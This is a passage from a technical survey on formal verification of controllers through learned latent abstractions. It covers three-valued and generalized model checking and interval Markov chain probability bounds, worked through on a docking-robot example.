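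In the experiments, the cells only approximate the borders of these regions, because the available code for computing transitions accepts only axis-aligned boxes. Reed and colleagues therefore use a grid with smaller cells near the borders. They count a cell as unsafe if it touches an unsafe region, and as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal region. This labeling is sound, but it brings back the loss along oblique boundaries.

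### How safe the hulls are

The encoder is a network in which every latent coordinate is a convex function of the input. Reed and colleagues add constraints meant to prevent *folding*, where the encoder sends two separate regions to the same latent points. For instance, the weight matrices must have full rank and the activation functions must be strictly increasing. They state a lemma that, under these constraints, every fibre (the set of inputs sent to a given latent point) is connected.

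The listed constraints do not quite ensure connected fibres. With softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), the encoder softplus(x) + softplus(−x) satisfies them but gives x and −x the same code. The appendix mentions an additional check that the encoder's matrix of derivatives has full rank. This example fails the check because its derivative is 0 at x = 0, so an engineer should treat the check as a requirement. The later steps still work without connected fibres, but their results are more conservative.

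A more serious question is why the formula for ε gives a smaller margin for a 26-dimensional region than for a 3-dimensional one. The samples come from a region scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. With 500,000 samples, δ = 10^-4 and an encoder that never stretches distances, ε is about 0.006 when reducing 3 dimensions to 2, and about 0.0002 when reducing 26 to 2. The smaller margin is odd because the same number of samples covers a 26-dimensional region much more thinly.

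A test confirms the suspicion. Suppose we draw 500,000 points uniformly from the 26-dimensional unit ball and keep only two coordinates of each. The true image of the ball is a disc of radius 1. The chance that a given point lands more than 0.9 from the centre is 0.19^13, or about 4 × 10^-10, so there will almost certainly be no samples beyond that distance, and enlarging their hull by 0.0002 will not close the gap of 0.1.

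Reed and colleagues instead sample their 26-dimensional system using known relations between the coordinates, so that only physically possible combinations occur. Of the 26 numbers, 24 are distance readings that follow from the robot's position in the room, and 500,000 positions cover a room densely. The hulls are therefore probably good, but the formula does not prove it. Reed and colleagues note that methods for verifying neural networks could replace the sampling with a guaranteed bound, though they would take much longer.

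### Transitions when the latent state leaves something out

An encoder that drops information also makes the future less predictable. Reed and colleagues illustrate this with the encoder z = x + y and a system whose next state is x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y. The next latent state is z′ = x′ + y′ = 1.1x, which depends on x alone. In the toy domain above, z = 0.5 allows any x from 0 to 0.5, so z′ can be anything from 0 to 0.55.

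Reed and colleagues therefore make the latent dynamics *set-valued*. Each latent state z has a set g(z) of possible successors, one for each environment state in its fibre. To learn these sets, they add a hidden coordinate c that stands for the missing information. In the toy system, c could be the ratio x/z, which gives z′ = 1.1cz. During training, a network computes c from the full state, and a *Gaussian process*, a regression method that also gives an error estimate, learns to predict z′ from z and c. During verification, c is unknown, so they take the lowest and highest predictions over all values of c and widen this range by a bound on the error.

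The finite model has a transition from one cell to another if the widened range from any point in the first cell touches the second. The error bound has to hold everywhere in the domain, whereas the VAE-MDP's transition loss is an average. The drawback is that the model lists which transitions might occur without giving their probabilities.

### Yes, no and unknown

The checker sorts the cells into three groups. It can find the *yes* cells by starting with the goal and repeatedly adding any cell that is not unsafe and whose successors are all already *yes* cells. A cell is a *no* cell if no path in the finite model leads from it to the goal without passing through an unsafe cell. All other cells are *unknown*.

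Only a *yes* verdict is a guarantee about the original system. With confidence 1 − δ, every state in the domain that encodes into a *yes* cell reaches the goal safely. This confidence applies to the sampled hulls, not to individual runs. If the hulls are large enough and the error bounds are correct, the verdict holds for all states in all *yes* cells. A *no* can be a false alarm, because an enlarged unsafe region also contains codes of safe states.

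If we ignore the docking robot's probabilities, state 6 is the goal, and we group states 2 and 4 with it because they lead only there. State 5 is *no*. States 1 and 3 are *unknown* because each can lead to a safe dock or to a scrape. Splitting them further would not settle which, because the robot's next move really is random.

### From 26 dimensions to two

Reed and colleagues tested the method on three systems and compressed each to two dimensions. The figures below are averages over five trials. δ is 10^-5 in the main text and 10^-4 in the appendix. Both values are consistent with the stated confidence of at least 99.99%.

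| System | Original dimensions | Time to build the finite model | Share of latent volume with a *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rotation | 3 | 495 s | 99.999% |
| The same with redundant coordinates | 6 | 1,817 s | 100% |
| The same with an obstacle | 6 | 4,227 s | 47% |
| Robot with range sensor | 26 | 6,239 s | 48% |

In the 3-dimensional system, each step rotates the state and moves it closer to the origin, and the goal is a small cube around the origin. Every starting point in the domain reaches the goal within six steps, so the correct answer is 100%. None of the three coordinates is redundant, so the encoder has to discard information about the state, but the result was still correct.

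The same kind of data-driven analysis failed in the original three dimensions. Some coordinates change slowly there, and given the uncertainty in the learned dynamics, the analysis could not rule out that the system stays in one cell forever, the same problem as in the traffic light example. Reed and colleagues explain that their latent coordinates mix slow and fast movements, so no cell has a transition to itself. An analysis in three dimensions with known dynamics also verified every starting point, so the failure came from the uncertainty and not from the number of dimensions.

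The 6-dimensional version adds three coordinates that can be computed from the others. An analysis in all six dimensions took 3,064 seconds and verified that only states already in the goal reach it.

With an obstacle, the share of *yes* cells falls to 47%, but it varied widely between trials (standard deviation 11 percentage points). Most of the remaining share is due to the method being conservative. The obstacle fills 0.75% of the domain of the three independent coordinates. Each step shrinks volumes to 34% of their size, so the starting points that enter the obstacle after one step fill at most 2.2% of the domain, and those that enter it after two steps at most 6.4%. Nearly all longer routes would have to start outside the domain, so at most about 10% of starting points can meet the obstacle. This figure is not directly comparable with shares of latent volume, but the runs that started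 in *no* cells also suggest that the method is conservative, since only about 40% of them hit the obstacle and the others reached the goal.

The 26-dimensional system is a robot that drives around obstacles to a goal. A neural network steers it using 24 range readings and the direction to the goal. The two-dimensional latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The result is less surprising than the number 26 suggests, because the robot's two position coordinates determine all the readings when the room and goal are fixed. If the robot also had momentum, or if the obstacles moved, two dimensions would leave out more, and each extra latent dimension would multiply the number of cells.

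Nearly all of the computation time goes into bounding the Gaussian process's predictions. In the robot example, building the first version of the finite model took about 11 minutes and ten rounds of splitting cells took another two hours, while model checking took less than a second per round.

Reed and colleagues show two runs near an obstacle, both starting in the same latent cell. One reaches the goal and the other collides. Neither robot is touching anything at the start, so the states in the cell may all have the same label even though they lead to different outcomes. The theorem is consistent with the experiment only if the cell is not classified as *yes*, and *unknown* is the most informative verdict that is correct for the whole cell. Smaller cells would help only if the encoder gives the two starting positions different codes.

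### What the guarantee requires

The unsafe regions and the goal must be convex sets in the original state space, or unions of convex pieces. This works for an obstacle described by coordinates but not for a world model whose only input is camera images, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a collision, and that set is unlikely to be convex. The method also assumes that the full state is observable, so it does not cover an encoder that infers speed from a history of images.

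The method requires deterministic dynamics, and Reed and colleagues list noise as an open problem. For a system like the docking robot, the method could at best show that a scrape is possible from state 1, not how likely it is.

The error bound for the Gaussian process needs a limit on how sharply the latent dynamics can change. A Lipschitz constant, which bounds how far apart two nearby states can move in one step, can provide this limit. But if the dynamics are unknown, the constant usually is too, and it has to be estimated from samples. If the estimate is too low, the finite model may lack a transition that the real system can make, and a *yes* may be wrong without any visible sign. The range readings make this harder because they jump when an obstacle's edge comes into view. Reed and colleagues cover each jump with a connected set of predictions, which results in more *unknown* cells.

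Training can also fail to produce a usable latent space. In a test on the 6-dimensional system, Reed and colleagues removed different terms from the training objective to make twelve reduced versions, and trained with each version twice. They judged that only three consistently gave a latent space that might be suitable for a finite model. In many of the other runs, the domain collapsed to a line or a point. Such a collapse is easy to notice, and it leads to missing verdicts rather than wrong ones.

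The method verifies one fixed controller, because the learned dynamics already include it. It does not design a controller, a problem Reed and colleagues also leave open. If an agent's policy changes during further training, the engineer must relearn the latent dynamics and rebuild the transitions before any *yes* applies to the new policy.

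## Model checking when some labels are unknown

Mixed abstract states can remain after all of these methods. A grid cell may straddle a slanted border, and an encoder may give a safe and an unsafe situation the same code. For the docking robot's block {4, 5}, an engineer had to choose between an all-members and an any-member label, and each makes only some verdicts reliable. With *three-valued model checking*, the engineer can instead mark *hit* as unknown in the block, and the checker returns true, false or unknown.

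### Three-valued labels

A *Kripke structure* is a labelled transition system in which every state has at least one successor. Bruns and Godefroid's *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* defines a *partial Kripke structure*, in which each proposition can be true, false or unknown in each state, but each transition is definitely present or absent. A proposition is true in an abstract state if it holds in all the state's members, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. The must-label lists the true propositions, and the may-label lists the true and unknown ones.

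"Unknown" can also mean that evidence is missing. If an engineer has only logged data for a cell and the data contain no hit, the safe value for *hit* is unknown, because the cell may contain a hit that was not logged.

Formulas get their values from a logic by Kleene. When both inputs are definite, the operators work as usual. The other cases are:

| φ | ψ | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
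| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown |

If we order the values as false < unknown < true, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. The temporal operators work the same way:

- X φ has the value of φ at the next step.
- G φ is the minimum of φ over all steps, and F φ is the maximum.
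- For φ U ψ, take each step k in turn and compute the minimum of ψ at step k and φ at all earlier steps. The value is the maximum of these results.
- "On every run" takes the minimum over all runs, and "on some run" takes the maximum.

A formula can be true on a run even if a label is unknown early in the run. Suppose a run passes through three blocks, where *clear* means ¬hit. In the first, the robot is clear and may or may not be docked. In the second, it is clear and not docked. In the third, it is docked, and *clear* is unknown. The formula clear U dock is true on this run because the robot is docked in the third block and clear in the first two, whether or not it is also docked in the first. Bruns and Godefroid use the same pattern to show that a checker cannot stop at the first unknown.

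*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Panduranga Rao, 2017) uses the same tables for Markov chains, but its printed definition of a false "until" is too broad. It would make ¬hit U dock both true and false on a run where the robot docks cleanly, then scrapes the wall and docks again. The definition above avoids this contradiction.

### What a definite verdict guarantees

A *completion* of a partial model settles all its unknowns. The formal definition resembles bisimulation, with a weaker condition on labels. A state t is *more complete* than a state s if both of the following hold:

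1. Every proposition that is true or false in s has the same value in t.
2. Every transition of s has a matching transition of t, and the reverse, with the successors related in the same way.

Bruns and Godefroid prove that if a formula is true or false in a partial model, it has the same value in every more complete model. This holds because Kleene's operators return true or false only when resolving the unknown inputs could not change the output. A result of "unknown" does not determine the formula's value in the more complete models.

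The theorem applies to abstraction because a completion may contain several versions of one abstract state. States 4 and 5 are both more complete than the block {4, 5} because *dock* is false in all three and all three lead only to state 6. The original six-state model is therefore a completion of the merged one, so every definite verdict on the merged model is correct for the robot.

Trying both possible labels for the block can give the wrong answer. The requirement "from state 3, the robot can hit the wall in the next step, and it can also avoid doing so" is false whether all of the block or none of it is labelled a hit, but it is true in the six-state model. Three-valued checking gives the answer "unknown", which is correct for the merged model.

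### Two ordinary checks

An engineer doesn't need a new model checker for this. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, reduce the problem to at most two ordinary checks:

1. Push all negations inwards until they stand directly in front of propositions. For example, ¬F hit becomes G ¬hit.
2. Replace each negated proposition with a new one, such as *clear* for ¬hit. It is unknown wherever the original is.
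3. Run a *pessimistic* check, which treats every unknown as false. If the formula passes, the answer is true.
4. Otherwise, run an *optimistic* check, which treats every unknown as true. If the formula fails, the answer is false.
5. If neither check settles the matter, the answer is unknown.

The block {4, 5} is neither *hit* nor *clear* in the pessimistic check, and both in the optimistic check. Without step 2, the pessimistic check would set *hit* to false and pass G ¬hit, the same mistake the majority label caused.

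The pessimistic check alone gives the sound passing verdicts described earlier for all-members labels. The optimistic check adds sound failing verdicts, but only if the block's transitions match those of its members in both directions. Block {4, 5} meets this condition, but existential abstraction does not ensure it in general.

For CTL, Bruns and Godefroid combine both checks in one search. Its running time grows in proportion to the formula's length times the size of the model, as it does for the ordinary algorithm. They also extend the two-check method to the μ-calculus. Arora and Panduranga Rao apply the method to Markov chains by running the unmodified model checker PRISM twice.

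### The docking robot with states 4 and 5 merged

Without probabilities, the merged model has two runs. One visits states 1, 2 and 6, the other visits states 1, 3, {4, 5} and 6, and both then stay in state 6. The table shows what the checks return when the formula must hold on every run.

| Formula | Pessimistic check | Optimistic check | Verdict | Original six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G F dock | pass | pass | true | true |
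| G (hit → X dock) | pass | pass | true | true |
| F hit | fail | fail | false | false |
| G ¬hit | fail | pass | unknown | false |
| ¬hit U dock | fail | pass | unknown | false |

"Always eventually dock" does not mention *hit*, so the mixed label cannot affect it. The second formula mentions *hit* but still holds, because the mixed block leads only to the dock. If the robot is touching the wall, it docks next, and if it isn't, the formula requires nothing. F hit is false because the run through state 2 never enters the mixed block.

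The two unknown verdicts concern the requirements the engineer cares about most. The verdict for G ¬hit is true if *hit* is false in every reachable block, false if some reachable block consists entirely of hits, and unknown otherwise. A single reachable mixed block therefore prevents a pass. Requirements to reach something, such as F dock, can still pass with mixed blocks if every run later enters a block that is definitely docked.

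Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues, in *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models*, describe three-valued checkers that return a possibly violating behaviour along with the verdict "maybe". For G ¬hit, this would be the run through {4, 5}, so the engineer would know which block to examine.

### States nobody has explored

Bruns and Godefroid developed the method for models too large to explore completely. They keep the explored states and add one extra state in which every proposition is unknown. They redirect every transition into an unexplored state to this extra state, which loops back to itself forever. This is sound even if the unexplored states lead back to explored ones, because every possible state is more complete than the extra one.

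The construction is of little use for a model like DreamerV3, in which any code can follow any other. Every explored state would have a transition to the extra state, so the checker could never find G ¬hit true, however many states the engineer explored. It could still find a definite violation.

### When "unknown" is too cautious

At the block {4, 5}, the formula hit ∨ ¬hit is unknown, because both halves are unknown and the maximum of two unknowns is unknown. The formula is nevertheless true in every completion. Kleene's rules combine the values of the two halves without taking into account that both depend on the same fact.

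As a result, two formulas with the same meaning can get different verdicts. At {4, 5}, X dock is true, but the longer formula (hit ∧ X dock) ∨ (¬hit ∧ X dock), which has the same meaning, is unknown. Simplifying a formula before checking it can therefore change the verdict from unknown to true or false.

Formulas that are neither always true nor always false can have the same problem. Suppose the robot has an alarm that is always off in this model, and the engineer checks F hit ∧ G (hit → alarm) from state 3. The formula requires the robot to hit the wall eventually and the alarm to be on at every hit. Both halves are unknown, so the verdict is unknown. But no completion satisfies the formula, because the second half fails if the robot hits the wall with the alarm off, and the first half fails if it never hits the wall.

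Godefroid and Piterman, in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, show the same pattern in a short program that calls an unknown function. Three-valued checking returns "unknown", although the requirement fails whatever the function does. A tool that responds by refining the model would start to analyse the function's code. Each predicate it adds can double the size of the model, and the analysis may never finish.

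This loss of precision can occur only if some proposition appears both with and without negation after step 1. If each proposition appears in only one form, the pessimistic and optimistic labellings are both completions. For example, with G ¬hit, the pessimistic labelling labels the whole block as a hit, and the optimistic one labels it all as clear. An unknown verdict then means that one completion violates the formula and another satisfies it, so no method could get a definite answer from the same model. Each proposition appears in only one form in all five formulas in the table, and in most safety and reach-avoid requirements.

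### Generalized model checking

For the remaining formulas, Bruns and Godefroid propose a *thorough* semantics, which returns "unknown" only if the completions really disagree. Computing it means answering two questions:

- Does some completion satisfy the formula? If not, the verdict is false.
- Does some completion violate it? If not, the verdict is true.

*Generalized model checking* is the problem of deciding whether some completion of a model satisfies a given formula. This is ordinary model checking if the model has no unknowns, but if everything is unknown, it amounts to deciding whether any model satisfies the formula.

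For LTL, an ordinary check is enough to answer the second question. Godefroid and Piterman describe a model in which the unknowns can take any combination of truth values each time a run visits a state. One can build it by replacing each mixed state with copies that have the same transitions, one for each combination. If the formula holds on every run of this larger model, it holds in every completion. For the merged robot, the block becomes one copy with *hit* and one without, which gives back the original six states. A state with u unknown propositions needs 2^u copies.

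The first question is much harder. Bruns and Godefroid originally stated that for LTL the time grows exponentially with the formula and quadratically with the model. Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof and corrected the result:

| Logic and notion of completion | Complexity in the formula | Time in the size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | quadratic |
| LTL, completions as defined above | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial, with a degree that depends on the formula |
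| LTL, settling each run separately | EXPSPACE-complete | linear |

Problems in EXPTIME can be solved in exponential time, those in 2EXPTIME in doubly exponential time, and those in EXPSPACE with exponential memory. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

The two LTL rows differ because we must fix a label before knowing what happens next. Suppose *hit* is unknown in the first state, which leads to one state with a hit and one without. The formula (hit ∧ X hit) ∨ (¬hit ∧ X ¬hit) is true when the next state has the same label as the first. If we could choose the first label separately for each run, every run could satisfy the formula. But a completion gives the first state a single label, which differs from the label of one of its two successors. The faulty proof used an automaton whose choices could depend on the future. The corrected proof uses a deterministic automaton,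 whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

These are worst cases. Godefroid and Piterman show that even with the stricter notion of completion, checking takes time linear in the size of the model for safety formulas and quadratic for requirements such as G F dock. An engineer who only wants to certify a system can also skip the hard question, because the ordinary check on the copied model is enough to prove that a formula holds in every completion.

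Even the thorough semantics treats unknown propositions as unrelated. In the Pendulum environment, a joint within 60 degrees of the reference position is also within 90 degrees of it. If a cell straddles both borders, both propositions are unknown, and the completions include an impossible state that is within 60 degrees but not within 90. The requirement that the first proposition implies the second then evaluates to unknown. The copied model can avoid this by omitting the copies whose labels cannot occur.

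### Must and may transitions

A mixed block can also have uncertain transitions, because its members may move to different blocks. A *may transition* connects two blocks if at least one member of the first can move into the second, as in existential abstraction. A *must transition* connects them if every member of the first can. Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt combined may and must transitions with three-valued labels in *Kripke modal transition systems*. Godefroid and Piterman note that these models are as expressive as partial Kripke structures and that their own complexity results apply to both.

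The values of "every successor satisfies φ" and "some successor satisfies φ" now depend on different transitions:

| Statement | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Every successor satisfies φ | φ is true after every may transition | φ is false after some must transition |
| Some successor satisfies φ | φ is true after some must transition | φ is false after every may transition |

In all other cases the value is unknown. The two-check method still works if the pessimistic check uses may transitions for "every" and must transitions for "some", and the optimistic check does the reverse.

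In the docking robot's label partition, the block N = {1, 2, 3, 4} has no must transitions, because its four members cannot all move into the same block in one step. "The robot eventually docks on every run", which caused a false alarm with existential abstraction, is now unknown. "Some run from here reaches a hit", which wrongly passed for states 2 and 4, is also unknown. "Whenever the robot hits the wall, it docks in the next step" is still true.

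A finer partition allows more definite answers. With the blocks {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}, both members of {1, 3} can move into {2, 4}, and both members of {2, 4} move to {6}. These are must transitions, so the checker can prove that from either state 1 or state 3 the robot is able to dock without a hit. It cannot prove that a hit is possible from {1, 3}, because only state 3 leads directly to state 5.

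In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, Godefroid (2013) argues that models with unknown labels can be used to prove or disprove any temporal-logic property. He also argues that checking them takes the same amount of computation as checking traditional abstractions, which can only be used to prove that a requirement holds on all runs.

For a learned world model, finding the must transitions may be the harder part. Reed and colleagues' error bounds give a range that contains all possible successors, but a successor inside the range need not occur. A range that touches three cells therefore gives three may transitions and no must transition. The engineer gets a must transition only if the ranges from all points of a cell lie within the same target cell.

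### Separate propositions for p and not-p

Most LTL model checkers accept only definite labels, so Reed and colleagues use an encoding that they attribute to *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers systems that move under random noise and switch between modes. Cauchi and colleagues choose cells to suit the system's dynamics, and these cells need not follow the borders of the labelled regions.

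The encoding gives each proposition p a partner that stands for ¬p, as *clear* does for *hit*. A cell carries either label only if all its members do, so a mixed cell carries neither. The engineer rewrites the formula as in the first two steps of the two-check method and runs an ordinary LTL check.

A passing verdict is sound for three reasons:

1. As with existential abstraction, every run of the system has a matching run through the cells.
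2. At each step, the cell's label is a subset of the label of the system's actual state, which carries exactly one proposition from each pair.
3. The rewritten formula contains no negation, so adding propositions to the labels can never make it false.

If the formula holds on every run through the cells, it therefore holds on every run of the system.

Reed and colleagues estimate the regions from sampled hulls, so the second step holds only with a certain confidence. They give a confidence of (1 − δ)^m for the label of a single state, where m is the number of original propositions. That figure does not cover a whole run, because a run may cross the same border in both directions and so depend on the hulls of both a region and its complement. If each of h hulls is too small with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one is too small is at most hδ. Adding a few propositions therefore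 lowers the confidence only slightly when δ is small. For example, two convex regions whose complements each consist of five convex pieces need 12 hulls, and with δ = 10^-4 the confidence is at least 99.88%.

The encoding is equivalent to the pessimistic check alone, so a failing verdict can mean either "false" or "unknown". In the merged docking model, both G clear and F hit fail because {4, 5} carries neither *clear* nor *hit*, but under three-valued checking G clear is unknown and F hit is false. Adding an optimistic check would not reliably distinguish the two cases for Reed and colleagues' models, because these have only may transitions, and a violating run through the cells may not exist in the real system.

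The formula hit ∨ clear also fails at {4, 5}, so the encoding loses the same precision as Kleene's logic. The copied model replaces the block with one copy labelled *hit* and another labelled *clear*, and the formula is true in both. Passing verdicts remain sound even with only may transitions, because at each step the system's actual state has the same label as one of the copies.

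## Probability bounds when some labels are unknown

Three-valued checking returned "unknown" for G ¬hit on the merged docking model. But the engineer's requirement was a limit on the probability of a hit, such as P≤0.05 [F hit]. Even if some labels are unknown, a model with transition probabilities gives a range for that probability, and the range may be enough to decide whether the robot meets the limit.

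### The basic bound

Call a block a *must-hit* block if *hit* is true in all its members, and a *may-hit* block if *hit* is true in at least one. On any run of the system, entering a must-hit block implies hitting the wall, and hitting the wall implies entering a may-hit block. Therefore

P(F must-hit) ≤ P(F hit) ≤ P(F may-hit).

A run that counts towards only the upper bound enters a may-hit block but never a must-hit block. That may-hit block must be mixed, so the gap between the bounds is at most the probability of ever visiting a mixed block. The gap can be smaller, and it is zero if every run that visits a mixed block later enters a must-hit block.

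For the reach-avoid formula ¬hit U dock, the lower bound is the probability that a run reaches a block where every member is docked, passing only through blocks without hits on the way. The upper bound is the probability that a run reaches a block where some member is docked without first passing through a block where every member is a hit. A run that visits no mixed block up to that point counts towards both bounds or neither, because all the labels involved are definite. The gap between the bounds is therefore at most the probability of visiting a mixed block no later than the first possible docking.

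These inequalities describe runs of the original system, while the checker computes probabilities on the finite model. The probabilities are the same in both if all members of a block have the same probability of moving into each block. This is the transition condition of bisimulation without the label condition. The block {4, 5} meets it, and so does {2, 4, 5}, because all three states lead only to state 6. If the members differ, the model needs intervals, explained below.

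### Which limits the bounds settle

A requirement P≤p [F hit] passes if the upper bound is at most p and fails if the lower bound is greater than p. Otherwise the verdict is unknown. From state 1 of the docking robot, this gives:

| Mixed block | Bounds on F hit | Passes if | Fails if | Unknown if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 5} | 0 to 1 | p = 1 | never | p < 1 |
| {4, 5} | 0 to 0.5 | p ≥ 0.5 | never | p < 0.5 |
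| none | 0.05 | p ≥ 0.05 | p < 0.05 | never |

When states 2, 4 and 5 are merged, every run visits the mixed block, so the upper bound is 100% and only the trivial limit of 100% can be verified. Separating state 2 halves the upper bound to 50%, which is still too high to verify the 5% limit. Neither of the first two models can show that the robot exceeds a limit, because neither has a reachable must-hit block and their lower bounds are therefore 0.

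The bounds are more useful when the mixed block is rarely visited. If the robot went from state 1 to state 3 only 2% of the time, the bounds with {4, 5} would be 0 and 0.02. The robot would then meet the 5% limit regardless of which members of the block are hits.

The starting block can be mixed too. If the robot starts somewhere in {4, 5}, the upper bound for F hit is 1, because the robot may already be touching the wall. Katoen, Klink and colleagues (2007) overlook this in an example in *Three-Valued Abstraction for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, which covers chains that can move at any moment instead of in fixed steps. They give 0.9037 as an upper bound on the probability of reaching, within 0.3 time units, a state where a proposition is false. But their starting block contains a state where the proposition is already false, so the bound should be 1. The correction does not change any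 of their reported final verdicts.

### Three-valued PCTL

Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006), in *Don’t Know in Probabilistic Systems*, build these comparisons into PCTL. For a path formula ψ, such as F hit or ¬hit U dock, let t be the probability that ψ is definitely true on a run, and f the probability that it is definitely false. If the model has intervals, t and f are the smallest values the intervals allow.

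| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| P≥p [ψ] | t ≥ p | f > 1 − p |
| P≤p [ψ] | f ≥ 1 − p | t > p |

In all other cases the value is unknown. The true probability of ψ lies between t and 1 − f. For F hit in the model with {4, 5}, t = 0 and f = 0.5, so the range is again 0 to 0.5.

Arora and Panduranga Rao define P≥p [ψ] as false if f ≥ 1 − p, where f is the probability that ψ is false. Using ≥ instead of > causes a contradiction when f = 1 − p. In the original six-state model, ¬hit U dock is true with probability 0.95 and false with probability 0.05, so their definition would make P≥0.95 [¬hit U dock] both true and false. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it first checks whether the formula is true with all unknowns set to false. Here it is, so the algorithm stops and correctly returns true.

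The two-check method from the previous section needs care with upper limits, which work like negations. If an engineer sets *hit* to false in {4, 5} for the pessimistic check and runs P≤0.05 [F hit], the checker computes a probability of 0 and the robot passes, the same error as with a majority label. Rewriting the formula as P≥0.95 [G clear], where *clear* again stands for ¬hit, fixes this. The pessimistic check then gives 0.5 and fails, while the optimistic check gives 1 and passes, so the verdict is unknown, as it should be.

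Arora and Panduranga Rao show how more unknown labels widen the range of probability thresholds for which a formula is undecided. They check P≥p [X q], where q is a proposition, on two small models with the same states but different numbers of unknown labels, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the first model, the formula is true up to p = 0.2, unknown from 0.3 to 0.7 and false from 0.8. In the second, which has more unknown labels, it is true up to 0.2 and unknown for every higher value tested.

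### Nested formulas

PCTL allows one probability bound inside another. Suppose a state is *risky* if the chance of a hit in the next step is at least 8%, written P≥0.08 [X hit]. In the six-state model, only state 3 is risky, with a 10% chance of a hit. The engineer may want to limit how often the robot enters such a state.

The checker works from the inside out, first computing a value for *risky* in every block and then treating *risky* as a new proposition. In the model with {4, 5}, state 3 moves into the mixed block with probability 1, so the bounds on its chance of a hit in the next step are 0 and 1. *Risky* is therefore unknown in state 3, although all the atomic propositions are definite there. *Risky* is false in every other block.

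The robot reaches state 3 with probability 0.5, so the probability of F risky from state 1 lies between 0 and 0.5. P≤0.6 [F risky] is therefore true even though the truth value of the inner formula is unknown, but P≤0.4 [F risky] is unknown. In the six-state model the probability is exactly 0.5, so the first requirement holds and the second fails.

An engineer who looks only for mixed atomic propositions would not expect an unknown at state 3. The block to examine is {4, 5}, one step after state 3.

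### Intervals for blocks whose members move differently

If members of a block have different transition probabilities, Fecher and colleagues record the smallest and largest probability of moving into each block. The result is an *interval Markov chain*, which they call an abstract Markov chain. For the block {1, 3} in the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6}, the intervals are:

| | Into {1, 3} | Into {2, 4} | Into {5} |
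|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Interval | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 |

To get the upper bound for F hit, the checker chooses probabilities within these intervals that add up to 1 and maximize the probability of F hit. Let x be the upper bound from {1, 3}. The bound is 1 from {5} and 0 from {2, 4}. The checker first gives every successor its minimum, which assigns 0.5 to {2, 4}. It then distributes the remaining 0.5 among the successors, starting with the one that has the highest bound. {5} gets its maximum of 0.1, and {1, 3} gets the other 0.4. So x = 0.1 + 0.4x, and x is about 0.17. The lower bound is 0, since the interval for {5} includes 0.

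No block in this partition is mixed, so the whole gap comes from the transitions. Neither state 1 nor state 3 has the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 that produce the upper bound. The intervals record the extremes for each successor separately, so they don't show which values occur together.

How much this costs depends on what the finite model stores:

| Treatment of {1, 3} | Bounds on F hit |
|---|---|
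| Intervals, without requiring a sum of 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Intervals, with a sum of 1 | 0 to 0.17 |
| The exact probabilities of each member | 0 to 0.1 |
| No merging | 0.05 from state 1, 0.1 from state 3 |

The third row turns the block into an MDP state with one action for each member. Fecher and colleagues note that this is more precise than intervals but keeps nearly all the distributions of the original model, so it may save little memory. Storing a separate distribution for each latent code in a block of millions would defeat the purpose of compression. Intervals need only two numbers for each pair of blocks.

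Intervals become uninformative if the blocks are too coarse. If states 1 to 4 form a single block, the intervals allow a 10% chance of a hit and a 90% chance of staying in the block at every step. The upper bound on the probability of eventually getting a hit is then 1, even though every block has a definite label.

If the model has both intervals and mixed labels, the upper bound counts mixed blocks as hits and uses the transition probabilities that make a hit most likely. Fecher and colleagues prove that every definite verdict on such a model, including those on nested formulas, is correct for the original Markov chain. Katoen and colleagues prove the same for continuous time. They test their method on a group of processors with an unlimited queue of jobs, merging all states with at least n queued jobs. As n rises from 1 to 9, the lower and upper bounds move closer together.

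Refining a partition does not always settle whether a formula holds. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Markov Chains*, by Huth, Piterman and Wagner, shows that some PCTL formulas are true of a Markov chain but cannot be proved on any finite abstraction of this type. This can happen only if the original chain is infinite, since a finite chain can serve as its own abstraction. A model with continuous latent states is infinite, so this limit can apply to it.

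The guarantee also requires each interval to contain the probabilities of every member. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) uses narrower intervals around values close to those of all the members. These intervals are not safe bounds on the original chain without an added error allowance. If the error per step is ξ, the allowance after k steps is 1 − (1 − ξ)^k. In an example that compresses 11 states to 3, the largest error per step is 0.05, so the allowance reaches 64% after 20 steps, the longest period tested.

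### Choosing a policy against the worst case

An *interval MDP* has a probability interval for each successor state under each action. A policy picks the action, and then an imagined opponent, usually called *nature*, picks probabilities within the intervals. Hashemi and colleagues distinguish verification from controller design. Verifying that a requirement holds under every policy means checking it against the worst choice of both action and probabilities, while designing a controller means finding the policy that does best against nature's worst choice.

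Suppose again that the docking robot can choose its first move, and that the model contains the mixed block {4, 5}. Moving to state 2 gives a hit probability of 0, and moving to state 3 gives a range of 0 to 1. A planner that minimises the worst-case hit probability therefore moves to state 2. With a majority label, the planner had no safety reason to prefer either move.

Planning for the worst case can also rule out the better route. If one corridor has a hit probability between 0.01 and 0.08 and another between 0.04 and 0.06, the planner takes the second, even if the true probability in the first is 0.01. But the chosen policy's hit probability is guaranteed to be at most 0.06, provided the intervals hold for every member of every block under the actions the policy uses.

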